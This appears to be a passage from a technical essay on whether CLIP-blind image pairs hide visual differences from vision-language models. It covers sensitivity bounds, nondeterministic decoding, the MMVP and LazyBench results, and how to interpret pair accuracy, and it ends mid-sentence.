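The philosopher Gary Hatfield disputes the inference that a metameric match shows a loss of visual information. On Barlow's view, the job of colour vision is to tell apart different distributions of energy over the spectrum, so every metameric match is a failure. In *Color Perception and Neural Encoding*, Hatfield (1992) replies that colour vision's job is more likely to be sorting the surfaces around an animal into useful classes.

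He imagines an animal whose colour vision serves to distinguish healthy green plants from soil and rocks. If two kinds of soil reflect light differently but look the same, the animal has lost nothing it needs, and it may even benefit from seeing fewer irrelevant differences. A material that would match the plants perfectly is no problem either, provided it doesn't occur where the animal lives. A metameric match therefore doesn't necessarily lose relevant information.

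CLIP fits this account quite well, since its training did little to reward recording which side a mug was on. If both arrangements get the same pooled embedding, that is weak evidence that CLIP is a bad encoder for matching captions. But if a user asks where the mug is, its position is relevant, and an answer made from identical inputs can't reflect it. Hatfield's objection is about whether this loss is a fault, and the argument from identical embeddings doesn't depend on that.

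His remark about materials that don't occur in an animal's surroundings also implies that two different images can share an embedding that still carries evidence about the feature on which they differ. Suppose that 99% of ordinary photographs with vectors very close to z(x) show the mug on the left. An engineer then alters a photograph y, which has the mug on the right, until its vectors equal z(x). The model answers "left" for both x and y. Its answer doesn't depend on which photograph it received, but it isn't a blind guess, because such vectors nearly always come from photographs with the mug on the left. The vectors lack the information that would separate x from y, but they may still contain good evidence about where mugs usually are in images like these. Pairs made by optimisation are especially open to this reading.

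### When the vectors are only close

For near-identical vectors, one can try to limit how much the output changes. A function f has a Lipschitz constant, here called its sensitivity constant, if there is a number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v, and the constant is the smallest L that works. If L is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3.

A language model's last step is the softmax function, which turns a score for each possible token into a probability. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that its sensitivity constant is 1/2, where earlier work had usually assumed 1. If K is the sensitivity constant of everything between the bottleneck and the scores, and d is the distance between z(x) and z(y), then

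‖p(· | x, q) − p(· | y, q)‖ ≤ ½ K d

where p(· | x, q) is the list of probabilities for the next token. When d is 0, this gives the exact result again.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model can answer only "left" or "right", the two images are 0.1 apart at its bottleneck, and K is 8. The scores can then move by at most 0.8, and the list of two probabilities by at most 0.4. Suppose the actual values are these:

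| Invented example | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Image y | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |

The scores changed by √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57, well within the limit. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it outputs "left" for x and "right" for y, and both are correct. A distance of 0.1 was enough for the model to distinguish the photographs.

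The same bound can sometimes rule out a flip. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 K d, which is about 1.13 here. If "left" led by 3 points for x, giving it a probability of 95%, it would still lead for y, with a probability of at least 87%. The distance d is therefore hard to interpret without the sensitivity constant K and the gap. It also depends partly on the choice of units, since doubling every vector doubles d and halves K.

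Getting a useful value of K for a real model is hard. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the standard rule that the constant for a stack of layers is at most the product of the constants for the single layers. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 2, the product would be about 4.3 billion, and the bound would allow any change at all. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes two further difficulties. Self-attention, the step that mixes information between tokens, has no finite constant unless its inputs are limited in size, and even then the constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A layer that adds its result to its own input, as transformer layers do, gets a bound of 1 + L, where L is the constant without that addition, so the product of these bounds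 never shrinks as layers are added. Real networks are probably much less sensitive than such products suggest, but this method can't show that they are.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the softmax, increases the constant in Nair's result. At temperature T the constant is 1/(2T), so it is 5 at a temperature of 0.1 and grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, the model picks the token with the highest score, so an arbitrarily small change in the scores can switch the answer if two tokens are tied.

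Small differences in token probability compound over long answers. If image y makes each token of a particular 100-token description 1% more probable than image x does, the whole description becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The bound also has to use distances between the representations the model actually receives. If a model reads patch tokens, a distance of 0.1 between pooled embeddings doesn't limit how much its answers can differ.

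### Other routes from the image to the answer

Even exact identity is not enough if the image has another way in. Some models combine CLIP with a second encoder, such as DINOv2. The bottleneck is then both sets of vectors together, and by the chain rule

I(D; Z₁, Z₂) = I(D; Z₁) + I(D; Z₂ | Z₁)

If a pair matches perfectly in CLIP, the first term is 0, but the second can still be as large as 1 bit. The pair therefore has to match in both encoders, which is much harder.

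Many systems preserve detail by sending the encoder a small copy of the whole picture plus several tiles cut from it at higher resolution. Cakiroglu and colleagues hid marks that vanish when software shrinks the image by half, but a tile cut at the original size would still contain them. In a system that makes more tokens for larger images, the number of tokens also gives the language model information about the picture, so two images have to produce the same number as well.

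A tool that zooms into the original file can give the model the missing visual information partway through its answer. Suppose images x and y initially have identical vectors. Any request the model might write, such as one to enlarge the lower left corner, then has the same probability for both. The software enlarges that part of the original file and sends it through the encoder. If the images differ there, the model's inputs differ from then on. The argument therefore applies only to what the model writes before the tool returns its result.

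A model's description of an image does not limit the visual information in its answer if the model can still use the visual tokens. A model like LLaVA-1.5 can use them up to the last word of its answer, so it can get a mug's position right even if its description leaves that out. *MIRL* (2026), a method for training vision-language models, treats the opening description as a bottleneck for the reasoning that follows. By analogy with the data processing inequality, it takes the information in the description as an upper limit on the information about the image in the final answer. The analogy may predict well which answers succeed, but matching descriptions of two images would not show that the model had no access to the difference between them.

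### When something else differs

Information that distinguishes the photographs can also reach the model without passing through the encoder. For example, if the system shows file names to the language model, the name mug_left.jpg can be enough to identify the photograph. Correct answers would then look like evidence that the embeddings differ. A date, a caption or a changed word in the question could have the same effect.

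Earlier conversation is a less obvious difference between the inputs. If a user shows x, gets the answer "left", and then shows y and repeats the question, the model has more text before its second answer than before its first. People seldom ask the same question twice about the same picture, so the model might say "right" only because the repeated question suggests that something has changed. Starting a new conversation for each image removes this difference.

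If both photographs are shown in one prompt and have the same vectors z, the model receives z twice. It may well report that the mug is on the left in the first image and on the right in the second. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the two copies of z have different positions in the prompt. But the premises imply that swapping the photographs leaves the entire input unchanged, so each possible comparison is as probable after the swap as before. A model that says "left, then right" in both orders will be correct in one of them.

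### Different answers from equal probabilities

Suppose all three premises hold and the model says "left" for x and "right" for y. The most likely explanation is sampling. At temperatures above zero, software draws each token at random according to its probability. If "left" has a probability of 0.6 for both images, two independent answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If "left" has a probability of 0.9, they will still differ with probability 0.18.

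So the contrapositive applies to how often a model gives each report, as in Teller's statistical version, and one pair of answers can't establish a difference in frequency. Even with 100 answers per image, if the true probability is 0.6 for both images, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the observed frequencies would be unremarkable.

This variation often persists at temperature zero, which ought to end it. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs can give different outputs even at that setting. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace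 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why the order of addition changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time. It argues that a server groups many users' requests into batches whose size varies with demand, and that the software adds in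 a different order for different batch sizes. After Horace He replaced the relevant operations with versions unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

An experiment on a much smaller model supports the batch explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B one at a time and then in batches of 32. The model's preferred next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run, it changed at none. All 62 changes came at steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, and the preferred token changed at only 4.4% of those steps.

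For an identically embedded pair, a model with no evidence about the mug's position and no strong habit of saying "left" may give the two possible answers nearly equal scores, and rounding can then decide between them.

The effect can be large when answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in a 32-bit format.

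Short answers about images seem to vary much less. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o classified the same 625 images 31 times at temperature zero, and its average accuracy of 81.3% had a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.18 points. Three open models, LLaVA-OV, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, showed no variation. The figure for GPT-4o doesn't show how often its answer to a single image changed, because changes that cancel out don't affect total accuracy.

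Rounding differences can look like a real difference between two images. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty stress that these rounding differences are not random, because the same batch shape produces the same result every time. If a researcher always sends x alone and y in a batch of 32, the answers could differ on every repetition even though the vectors are identical. The batch is therefore one of the "other inputs" that must be the same for both images. On a machine where repeated runs agree exactly, with batch size and everything else fixed, a single pair of different answers at temperature zero proves that the model's inputs differed.

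## Whether CLIP-blind pairs hide the difference from the language model

CLIP-blind pairs don't satisfy the first premise of the argument from identical embeddings, because their pooled embeddings are only similar and most vision-language models read the patch tokens instead. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from experiments on whether such pairs hide their differences from the language model in practice. *Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes the failures of vision-language models to details that CLIP's encoder leaves out. Li and colleagues reply that LLaVA-1.5 can often recover such details from the same encoder.

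### Erroneous agreement between sentences

Researchers first used the method for finding CLIP-blind pairs on sentences. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) wanted to find mistakes in image generators without generating any images. Many of these generators first turn the user's prompt into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" lead to the same picture, the picture must be wrong for at least one of them. Tong and colleagues called it an erroneous agreement when two inputs produce the same output but shouldn't.

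To avoid running the generators, they compared CLIP embeddings and took a high cosine similarity as a sign that the outputs would match. To ensure that the sentences differed in meaning, they kept only pairs with a similarity below 0.7 in another text model, DistilRoBERTa. They found over two million such pairs among 616,767 captions from MS-COCO. GPT-4 sorted the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity into general kinds of failure, such as ignoring negation, number or spatial relations, and then wrote new pairs of each kind.

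Two of the researchers judged pictures that four image generators made from 100 of these new pairs. At least one picture was wrong in 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% of pairs made by the same procedure without the search for high similarity. High similarity between text embeddings is therefore a good predictor of errors in the generated pictures.

Failures on prompts found through CLIP are only weak evidence that CLIP is the cause. Tong and colleagues also gave 27 prompts to DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, and to DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. About 70% of the prompts failed in each. The prompts came from figures showing failures in an earlier version of the paper, so the rate isn't representative, but the results show that prompts found through CLIP can also fail in a system that doesn't use it. The other encoders may have the same blind spots, as Tong and colleagues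 suspect, or such prompts may be hard to draw correctly.

An appendix to the paper notes that if two CLIP embeddings differ even slightly, a downstream system could in principle use the difference to make different pictures. This matters a great deal for the later dispute. Erroneous agreement began as an easy way to find likely failures, and its inventors knew that high similarity didn't prove that any information was missing.

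### The MMVP benchmark

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and a new team then applied the idea to images. They searched for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. DINOv2 tends to keep more visual detail than CLIP, so a low similarity there suggests that the two images look different. The team inspected the pairs by hand, picked out a visible difference in each and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed.

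The resulting benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. The team scored models by pair accuracy and asked each question in a new conversation.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average, so they were right about both images in at least 91.4% of the pairs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model for images at the time, was right about both in 38.7%. Every other model except Google's Gemini scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The team collected these scores in late 2023, so they are evidence only about how models of that time used CLIP.

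GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- positional and relational context
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

To see whether larger encoders would do better, the team made a second benchmark with 15 pairs of images for each pattern. CLIP-type models had to match the two images in each pair with two captions. The best of ten models matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly. The largest, with about five billion parameters, matched 33.3%, and the 336-pixel version of OpenAI's CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 uses, matched 20.0%. Larger networks and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state. No model matched more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs correctly.

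### The case that the encoder loses the detail

The MMVP team argues that vision-language models inherit these weaknesses from CLIP. Part of their evidence is that, across the nine patterns, CLIP's performance correlates with that of LLaVA-1.5 (0.87) and InstructBLIP (0.71), which both use CLIP's encoder.

With only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9 by the usual formula. The closed models are a bigger problem for this argument. Bard and Gemini have correlations of 0.79 and 0.72 with CLIP, about as high as InstructBLIP's, although Google hadn't said that they use CLIP. The team takes this as a sign that closed models share CLIP's limitations. But the same correlations would appear if some patterns were hard for any model that learns from captioned images, since captions rarely include details such as which way a dog is facing.

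The team also checked whether the language model caused the errors. GPT-4V's pair accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options, and was 37.3% when they labeled the options with numbers instead of letters. They conclude that the problem lies in vision. The swap rules out a strong preference for whichever option comes first. But a language model that received the dog's direction and didn't use it would also score about the same after the swap, so this result can't show whether the information was missing or just unused.

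Adding a second encoder is a better test, because it changes what the language model receives. The team gave LLaVA-1.5 DINOv2's patch tokens interleaved with CLIP's in spatial order. Pair accuracy on MMVP rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, and in the original LLaVA it rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. The extra tokens alone probably don't explain this, since going from 256 to 576 CLIP tokens had raised the original LLaVA's score only from 5.5% to 6.0%.

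So DINOv2 helps, but these numbers are also evidence against the team's explanation. The team selected MMVP pairs whose images differ a lot in DINOv2. If loss in CLIP were the main obstacle, giving the language model DINOv2's tokens should have removed most of it. Yet LLaVA-1.5 still failed on more than two thirds of the pairs. DINOv2's vectors might differ in ways unrelated to the question, which would explain some of these failures, but it seems unlikely to explain most of them, given how obvious the differences are to people.

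With 576 tokens from a CLIP encoder, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5, which has a better connector and better training data, scored 24.7%. This improvement was larger than any gain from adding DINOv2. However, 24.7% is about what random guessing would score, and a model that stops giving the same answer for both images in a pair can gain points without distinguishing the images any better.

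### The same encoder with different results

Li and colleagues directly tested whether high similarity between two images' embeddings means that a model can't tell them apart. On left–right pairs from What'sUp, with an average similarity of 0.995, CLIP was right about both photographs in only 1.9% of pairs, but LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, was right about both in 98.1%.

Their other figure for LLaVA-1.5 on these photographs, 93.2%, comes from comparing the probabilities of "Yes" for the two captions, which is closer to how CLIP chooses. They got 98.1% by asking whether one object is to the left or right of the other and scoring the word the model wrote.

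The table shows pair accuracy on all four sets of What'sUp photographs, with LLaVA-1.5 scored by its written answers. The last column is for a version of LLaVA-1.5 that receives only the [CLS] token.

| Photographs | Average pooled similarity | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5, [CLS] token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, left/right | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Set A, on/under | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% | 8.7% |
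| Set B, left/right | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% | 4.9% |
| Set B, front/behind | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% | 12.7% |

LLaVA-1.5 did worst on the second set, where the photographs have less similar pooled embeddings than those in the first. It should have done worst on the first set if pooled similarity measured how much of a difference reaches the model. Evidently, a cosine similarity of 0.995 between pooled embeddings is very weak evidence of whether LLaVA-1.5 can tell two photographs apart.

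Li and colleagues chose the wording of the questions to suit the model. When they told it to "Answer on or under", it did badly on the on/under photographs, so they used "Choose from the two options" instead. This is fair when the aim is to show that the information reaches the language model, because no wording can supply an object's position if the model hasn't received it. But a low score could be due to the wording. The number of options also matters. With four captions per photograph, LLaVA-1.5 picked the right one for only 62.1% of the photographs in set A.

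The result also holds for everyday photographs, not just objects on a tabletop. On photographs from the MS-COCO and GQA collections, LLaVA-1.5 picked the right one of two captions that differ in one preposition 82 to 96% of the time. CLIP was right 47 to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The results on What'sUp refute the general rule that a similarity above 0.95 hides the difference from the language model, but they don't show whether it is hidden on MMVP, where the pairs are of another kind. Only one object moves between the two photographs in a What'sUp pair, so almost any encoder would give them a high similarity. The images in an MMVP pair are separate photographs that look quite different, and CLIP puts them close together anyway.

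### One vector instead of 576

The experiment in the last column of the table comes closest to a real bottleneck. Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that its language model received a single vector per image, the [CLS] token, instead of the 576 patch tokens. CLIP computes its pooled embedding from the same token, so a high pooled similarity is some evidence that this model's inputs are alike, which it isn't for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5.

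Its pair accuracy was between 4.9% and 12.7%, well below chance, so like CLIP it tended to give the same answer for both photographs. The scoring method made a difference of only about five points in the earlier comparison, far too little to explain the gap between this version and the ordinary LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the patch tokens are one of the main reasons LLaVA-1.5 does better than CLIP.

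Even here, the [CLS] tokens of two What'sUp photographs differ slightly, and the language model might have learned to use the difference with more training or a better connector. CLIP also applies a final projection to the [CLS] token, so the published similarities don't give the distance between the vectors that this model receives. The low scores show that the model didn't use the difference, but they leave open whether it could have.

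A related experiment suggests that the size of the vector isn't the problem. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that works like CLIP by training it to place its embedding of an image close to that of the right caption. They used the last layer's vector for the last token as the image's embedding and kept CLIP's encoder frozen. When the prompt included the question about the objects' positions, pair accuracy was 95.1% on set A's left–right photographs and 100% on set B's. When the prompt was just "Represent the given image", pair accuracy was between 0.0% and 2.0% on all four sets.

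In both cases the model had the same patch tokens and had to summarize them in one vector. With the question in the prompt, it could include the objects' positions in that vector, but without the question it produced a general summary in which the positions were no longer usable. CLIP always computes its pooled embedding without a question, so the details it keeps can't depend on what is asked. Including the question didn't help with every spatial relation, and pair accuracy was only 35.9% for on/under and 22.5% for front/behind.

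### Unused differences in MMVP pairs

Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 did about as badly on MMVP itself as in the original study. After correcting some mislabelled images, they judged the answers by hand because GPT-4 had made several mistakes as a judge. LLaVA-1.5 was right about both images in 25.3% of the pairs. They rewrote the questions as captions to test CLIP, which was right about both images in 14.0% of the pairs.

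To find out whether the difference between the images had reached the output at all, they relaxed the scoring. A model now got a point if replacing one image with the other shifted its scores for the answers in the right direction, even if it didn't choose the right answer for both images. Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 80% for the butterfly with open wings and 75% for the one with closed wings. It answers "open" both times, so it gets no point under the original rule. It gets one under the relaxed rule because the probability of "open" is higher for the open wings.

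By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3 percentage points above chance and CLIP scored 14.0 points above it. With 150 pairs, luck would rarely produce a margin of more than about 8 points. So in many MMVP pairs, the relevant detail affects LLaVA-1.5's output, but too weakly to change the answer. Two images with identical inputs could not produce this effect.

The result for CLIP is even stronger evidence against the idea that these pairs hide their differences. CLIP scores captions using only the pooled embedding, which is supposed to match for the two images. If its scores still tend to move in the right direction, even the pooled embeddings contain some usable information about the detail that differs.

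Li and colleagues also tried a different way of producing answers, which computes the model's scores for each token with and without the image. Unless the model is already confident, the method adds a multiple of the difference to the scores. This favours words that the image makes more likely over words that merely fit the question. It raised LLaVA-1.5's pair accuracy on MMVP by about 6 points, about as much as adding DINOv2's tokens did, without giving the language model any new visual information. An improvement after adding DINOv2 is therefore poor evidence that CLIP had lost the detail, since better use of CLIP's own tokens can help as much.

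CLIP's encoder may still lose some details entirely. LLaVA-1.5 fails on most MMVP pairs, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the detail behind a particular failure is missing, present but hard to extract, or available but unused.

### Details that models describe correctly but get wrong when asked

If a model answers a yes/no question about a detail wrongly but can describe that detail correctly, the detail probably reached its language model. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called LazyBench to look for such cases. The researchers collected pairs of images from ImageNet and MMVP with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and wrote yes/no questions about the visible differences. They kept 101 images for which GPT-4V had answered wrongly. For each image, they added a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question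 and a request to describe the same detail.

One image shows a motorcycle racer in a sleeveless racing suit. The yes/no question is whether the suit has long sleeves, and the request is to describe what the racer is wearing on his upper body. The table gives the accuracy of five models, including their accuracy on yes/no questions when they describe the detail first.

| Model | Yes/no | Yes/no after describing | Description |
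|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 64.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4V | 28.7% | 52.5% | 71.3% |

All five models were better at describing the detail than at answering the yes/no question. Zhao and colleagues call this laziness, and found that GPT-4V described the detail correctly in 71% of the cases where it got the yes/no question wrong.

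The design of LazyBench exaggerates the gap. The right answer to every yes/no question is "no", so a model that tends to answer "yes" scores badly whatever visual information it receives. Zhao and colleagues left out the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. GPT-4V's yes/no score is also low because Zhao and colleagues picked images that it had already got wrong. This second problem doesn't apply to the other models, and GPT-4o still scored 24 points higher on descriptions than on yes/no questions.

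The descriptions are the more informative half of the experiment. A model could guess that a racer's suit has sleeves, since most do, but it is less likely to guess that this one is a black and yellow vest with the number 61 on it. When a model describes an image from a CLIP-blind pair that specifically and correctly, the detail has very probably reached it. Correct descriptions of both images in each pair would be stronger evidence, because a model that assumes the same thing about both images will describe one of them correctly by luck. LazyBench scores single images, so it can't rule this out.

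Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern outside CLIP-blind pairs. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 1,000 yes/no questions from a common benchmark of everyday photographs and got 192 wrong. In 79 of those cases, its description of the image contained the right answer. For example, it said a bed wasn't made, then described it as neatly made, with a white bedspread. GPT-4o did the judging, and some of the benchmark's questions are vague, so the count is approximate.

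### Charts before and after training

Charts are useful for studying what an encoder preserves, because the answer to a question about one often depends on a small mark and can't be guessed from the chart's general look. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separates wrong answers that occur because the encoder's vectors lack the information from those that occur because the language model fails to extract it.

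They first tested whether the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 could match a chart to the right caption among several similar ones. On FigureQA, a set of simple plots, it was right 48.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On the easy items of DVQA, a set of bar charts, it was right 28.9% of the time, where guessing gives 25.8%. The reasoning behind MMVP would imply that CLIP discards what matters in a chart. A LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary training also scored near chance, with 51.2% on FigureQA and 25.8% on DVQA.

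They then trained this LLaVA-1.5 on 250,000 chart examples with the encoder frozen, and its accuracy rose to 78.4% on FigureQA and 79.9% on the easy part of DVQA. The encoder produced the same vectors before and after training, so the information must already have been in the patch tokens, unless the model had merely learned which answers are common in these datasets. That may account for some of the gain, but accuracy on ChartBench's yes/no questions also rose, from 53.0% to 73.4%, even though ChartBench wasn't part of the training.

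Liu and colleagues also trained CLIP itself on about eight million examples, with deliberately wrong captions that differ from the right ones in a single fact, and built a new LLaVA on the improved encoder. Accuracy rose again, to 86.2% on FigureQA and 86.1% on easy DVQA, and the average over all their chart tests rose from 53.2% to 56.0%. So the original encoder either loses some detail or stores it in a form the language model can't easily use. For charts, at least, most of the initial failure came from extraction and a smaller part from the encoder.

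A model's failure on a CLIP-blind pair does not prove that the information distinguishing the images is missing. Before the chart training, a researcher could have tested CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, found both at chance, and taken the two results together as evidence that the information was missing, which would have been wrong for most of the charts.

### Visual information that loses to expectation

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside the language model when a vision-language model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow". The study tested ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 images of objects in unusual colours, and on others of objects with unusual sizes.

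For each object, they ran the model on the altered image and on a normal one, and measured the distance between its internal vectors in the two runs. If wrong answers came from failing to encode the colour, the distance should be smaller when the model wrongly answers "yellow" than when it correctly answers "blue". In most of the models, it was about the same. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors, could identify the colour about equally well in both cases, and could do so after only a tenth of the language model's layers.

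To test whether this information affects the answer, they replaced the internal vectors from the blue-banana run with those from the yellow-banana run. This changed the answer from the visible colour to the expected one in 60 to 84% of cases. In most models, replacing only the vectors at the image positions had nearly the same effect, while replacing those at the text positions had almost none.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap between the final scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicts success much better than the strength of the internal difference does. This is weaker evidence than the probe and the replacement experiment, because the final scores determine the answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B is one exception to the pattern. Its internal difference was 20% larger when its answer matched the image, so how strongly it represents the colour may partly affect its answer.

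The blue banana study shows that a wrong report doesn't prove that visual information is missing, but it doesn't show that the information is present in any particular MMVP pair. CLIP represents colour well and easily separates a blue banana from a yellow one, while its vectors for a dog facing left and a dog facing right may be much closer together. Finding out whether the patch tokens contain the information in such cases would require training the same kind of probe on images that differ in the way MMVP pairs do.

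The general view of these failures has nevertheless shifted. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists CLIP-blind pairs among the cases in which vision-language models neglect the image, along with models whose answers don't change when the image is completely blurred. It attributes this neglect to questions whose wording often predicts the answer better than the pixels do, and to benchmarks that reward models for relying on that wording. A model would give the same answer for both images in an MMVP pair if it relied on the wording, but also if it received the same vectors for both images, so the low scores fit either explanation.

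### Which pairs are negative controls for which systems

A published CLIP-blind pair can be a reasonable negative control for one system and useless for another that contains the same encoder, depending on what each system's language model receives.

| System | What it receives from the image | Is a published CLIP-blind pair a negative control? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing between captions | The pooled embedding | Only roughly, since its scores still tend to shift the right way |
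| LLaVA-1.5 retrained on the [CLS] token | One vector | Perhaps roughly, if the two [CLS] tokens are also very close |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 patch tokens | No |
| LLaVA-1.5 with DINOv2 added | Patch tokens from both encoders | No, because the MMVP team chose images that differ in DINOv2 |
| GPT-4V and other closed models | Not public | Nobody outside the company can tell |

The left–right photographs in What'sUp would make a good positive control for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, which tells them apart almost every time. Their pooled embeddings have a similarity of 0.995, which is higher than the MMVP threshold requires. A researcher who used them as a negative control because of that similarity would wrongly conclude from the model's correct answers that it can report on information it never received.

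The images that Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed work as a negative control for LLaVA-1.5-7B because all their patch tokens match. The photographs in MMVP look more natural, but a wrong answer on an MMVP pair could mean either that LLaVA-1.5 lacked the detail or that it had the detail and didn't use it.

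## What a model's two answers on a pair reveal

A single failure can't show whether a model lacked a detail or didn't use it, but the pattern of answers over many pairs can sometimes rule out that the model lacked it. The method needs two images with different right answers to the same two-option question, such as whether the mug is to the left or right of the plate. As before, the mug is on the left in photograph x and on the right in photograph y.

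### The answers to expect if the difference is missing

Suppose the difference never reaches the model. It then says "left" with the same probability p for both photographs. If each question starts a new conversation, the two answers are independent, and there are four possible results:

| Answer for x | Answer for y | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Both right | p(1 − p) |
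| Right | Left | Both wrong | (1 − p)p |
| Left | Left | One right | p² |
| Right | Right | One right | (1 − p)² |

The model is as likely to get both answers wrong as to get both right. Pair accuracy is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half and only 9% when p is 0.9. Expected individual accuracy is always 50%, because a habit of saying "left" helps with x exactly as much as it hurts with y:

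½ [p + (1 − p)] = ½

The value of p can differ from pair to pair. For example, a model might usually say "left" about mugs and "right" about lamps. Within each pair, the model is still as likely to get both answers correct as both wrong, so the expected numbers of these two outcomes are equal over any collection of pairs.

With fully repeatable decoding, p can only be 0 or 1. The model gives the same answer for both photographs, so exactly one answer in every pair is right and pair accuracy is zero. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Same Reward, Different Skills* for any model that always picks its most probable answer and whose answer doesn't depend on the image. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed it in *Beyond Correct Answers*. They showed six models two images and asked of each whether a statement such as "the cup is left of the bowl" was true, when it was true of only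 one. When they replaced both images with the same grey canvas, five of the models answered exactly 50% of the individual questions correctly and got no pair entirely right. The sixth often replied with something other than the two permitted letters.

Refusals and other answers don't upset the symmetry if we count them separately. Suppose that, for either image, a model says "left" with probability p₁, "right" with probability p₂, and otherwise refuses or gives some other answer. The chance that it gets both images correct is p₁p₂, and the chance that it swaps the two answers is the same. So "both wrong" must include only pairs where the model swapped the answers.

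### Why 25% is the wrong threshold

Researchers usually compare pair accuracy with 25%, the score expected from flipping a coin for each answer. *Eyes Wide Shut?* and *VLM2-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on matching visual cues across images, both use this figure.

But a model that lacks the visual difference usually leans towards one answer and can score anywhere from 0 to 25%. A model that does receive the difference can score in the same range. Let a be the probability of "left" for x, and b the probability of "left" for y. Then

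P(both right) = a(1 − b)

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)b

P(both right) − P(both wrong) = a − b

Suppose a model answers "left" with probability 0.95 for the photograph where that is correct and 0.80 for the one where it is wrong. It gets both right 19% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Its pair accuracy is below 25%, yet changing the photograph moves the probability of "left" by 15 percentage points, which equals the gap between 19% and 4%. Pair accuracy reliably above 25% refutes the claim that the model has no information about the difference between the photographs, because no model without that information can do that well on average. A score near or below 25% is possible whether or not the model has it.

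*WorldFact-Bench* shows how misleading pair accuracy can be. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFact-Bench*, tested models on 1,000 pairs, each made up of an original image and a copy edited to contradict a fact. The model had to call each image real or fake. InternVL3.5-8B was right about both images in 8.86% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 8.06%, so InternVL seems slightly better. But the share of pairs in which a model was wrong about both follows from its accuracy on real images (R), its accuracy on fake images (F) and its pair accuracy (P):

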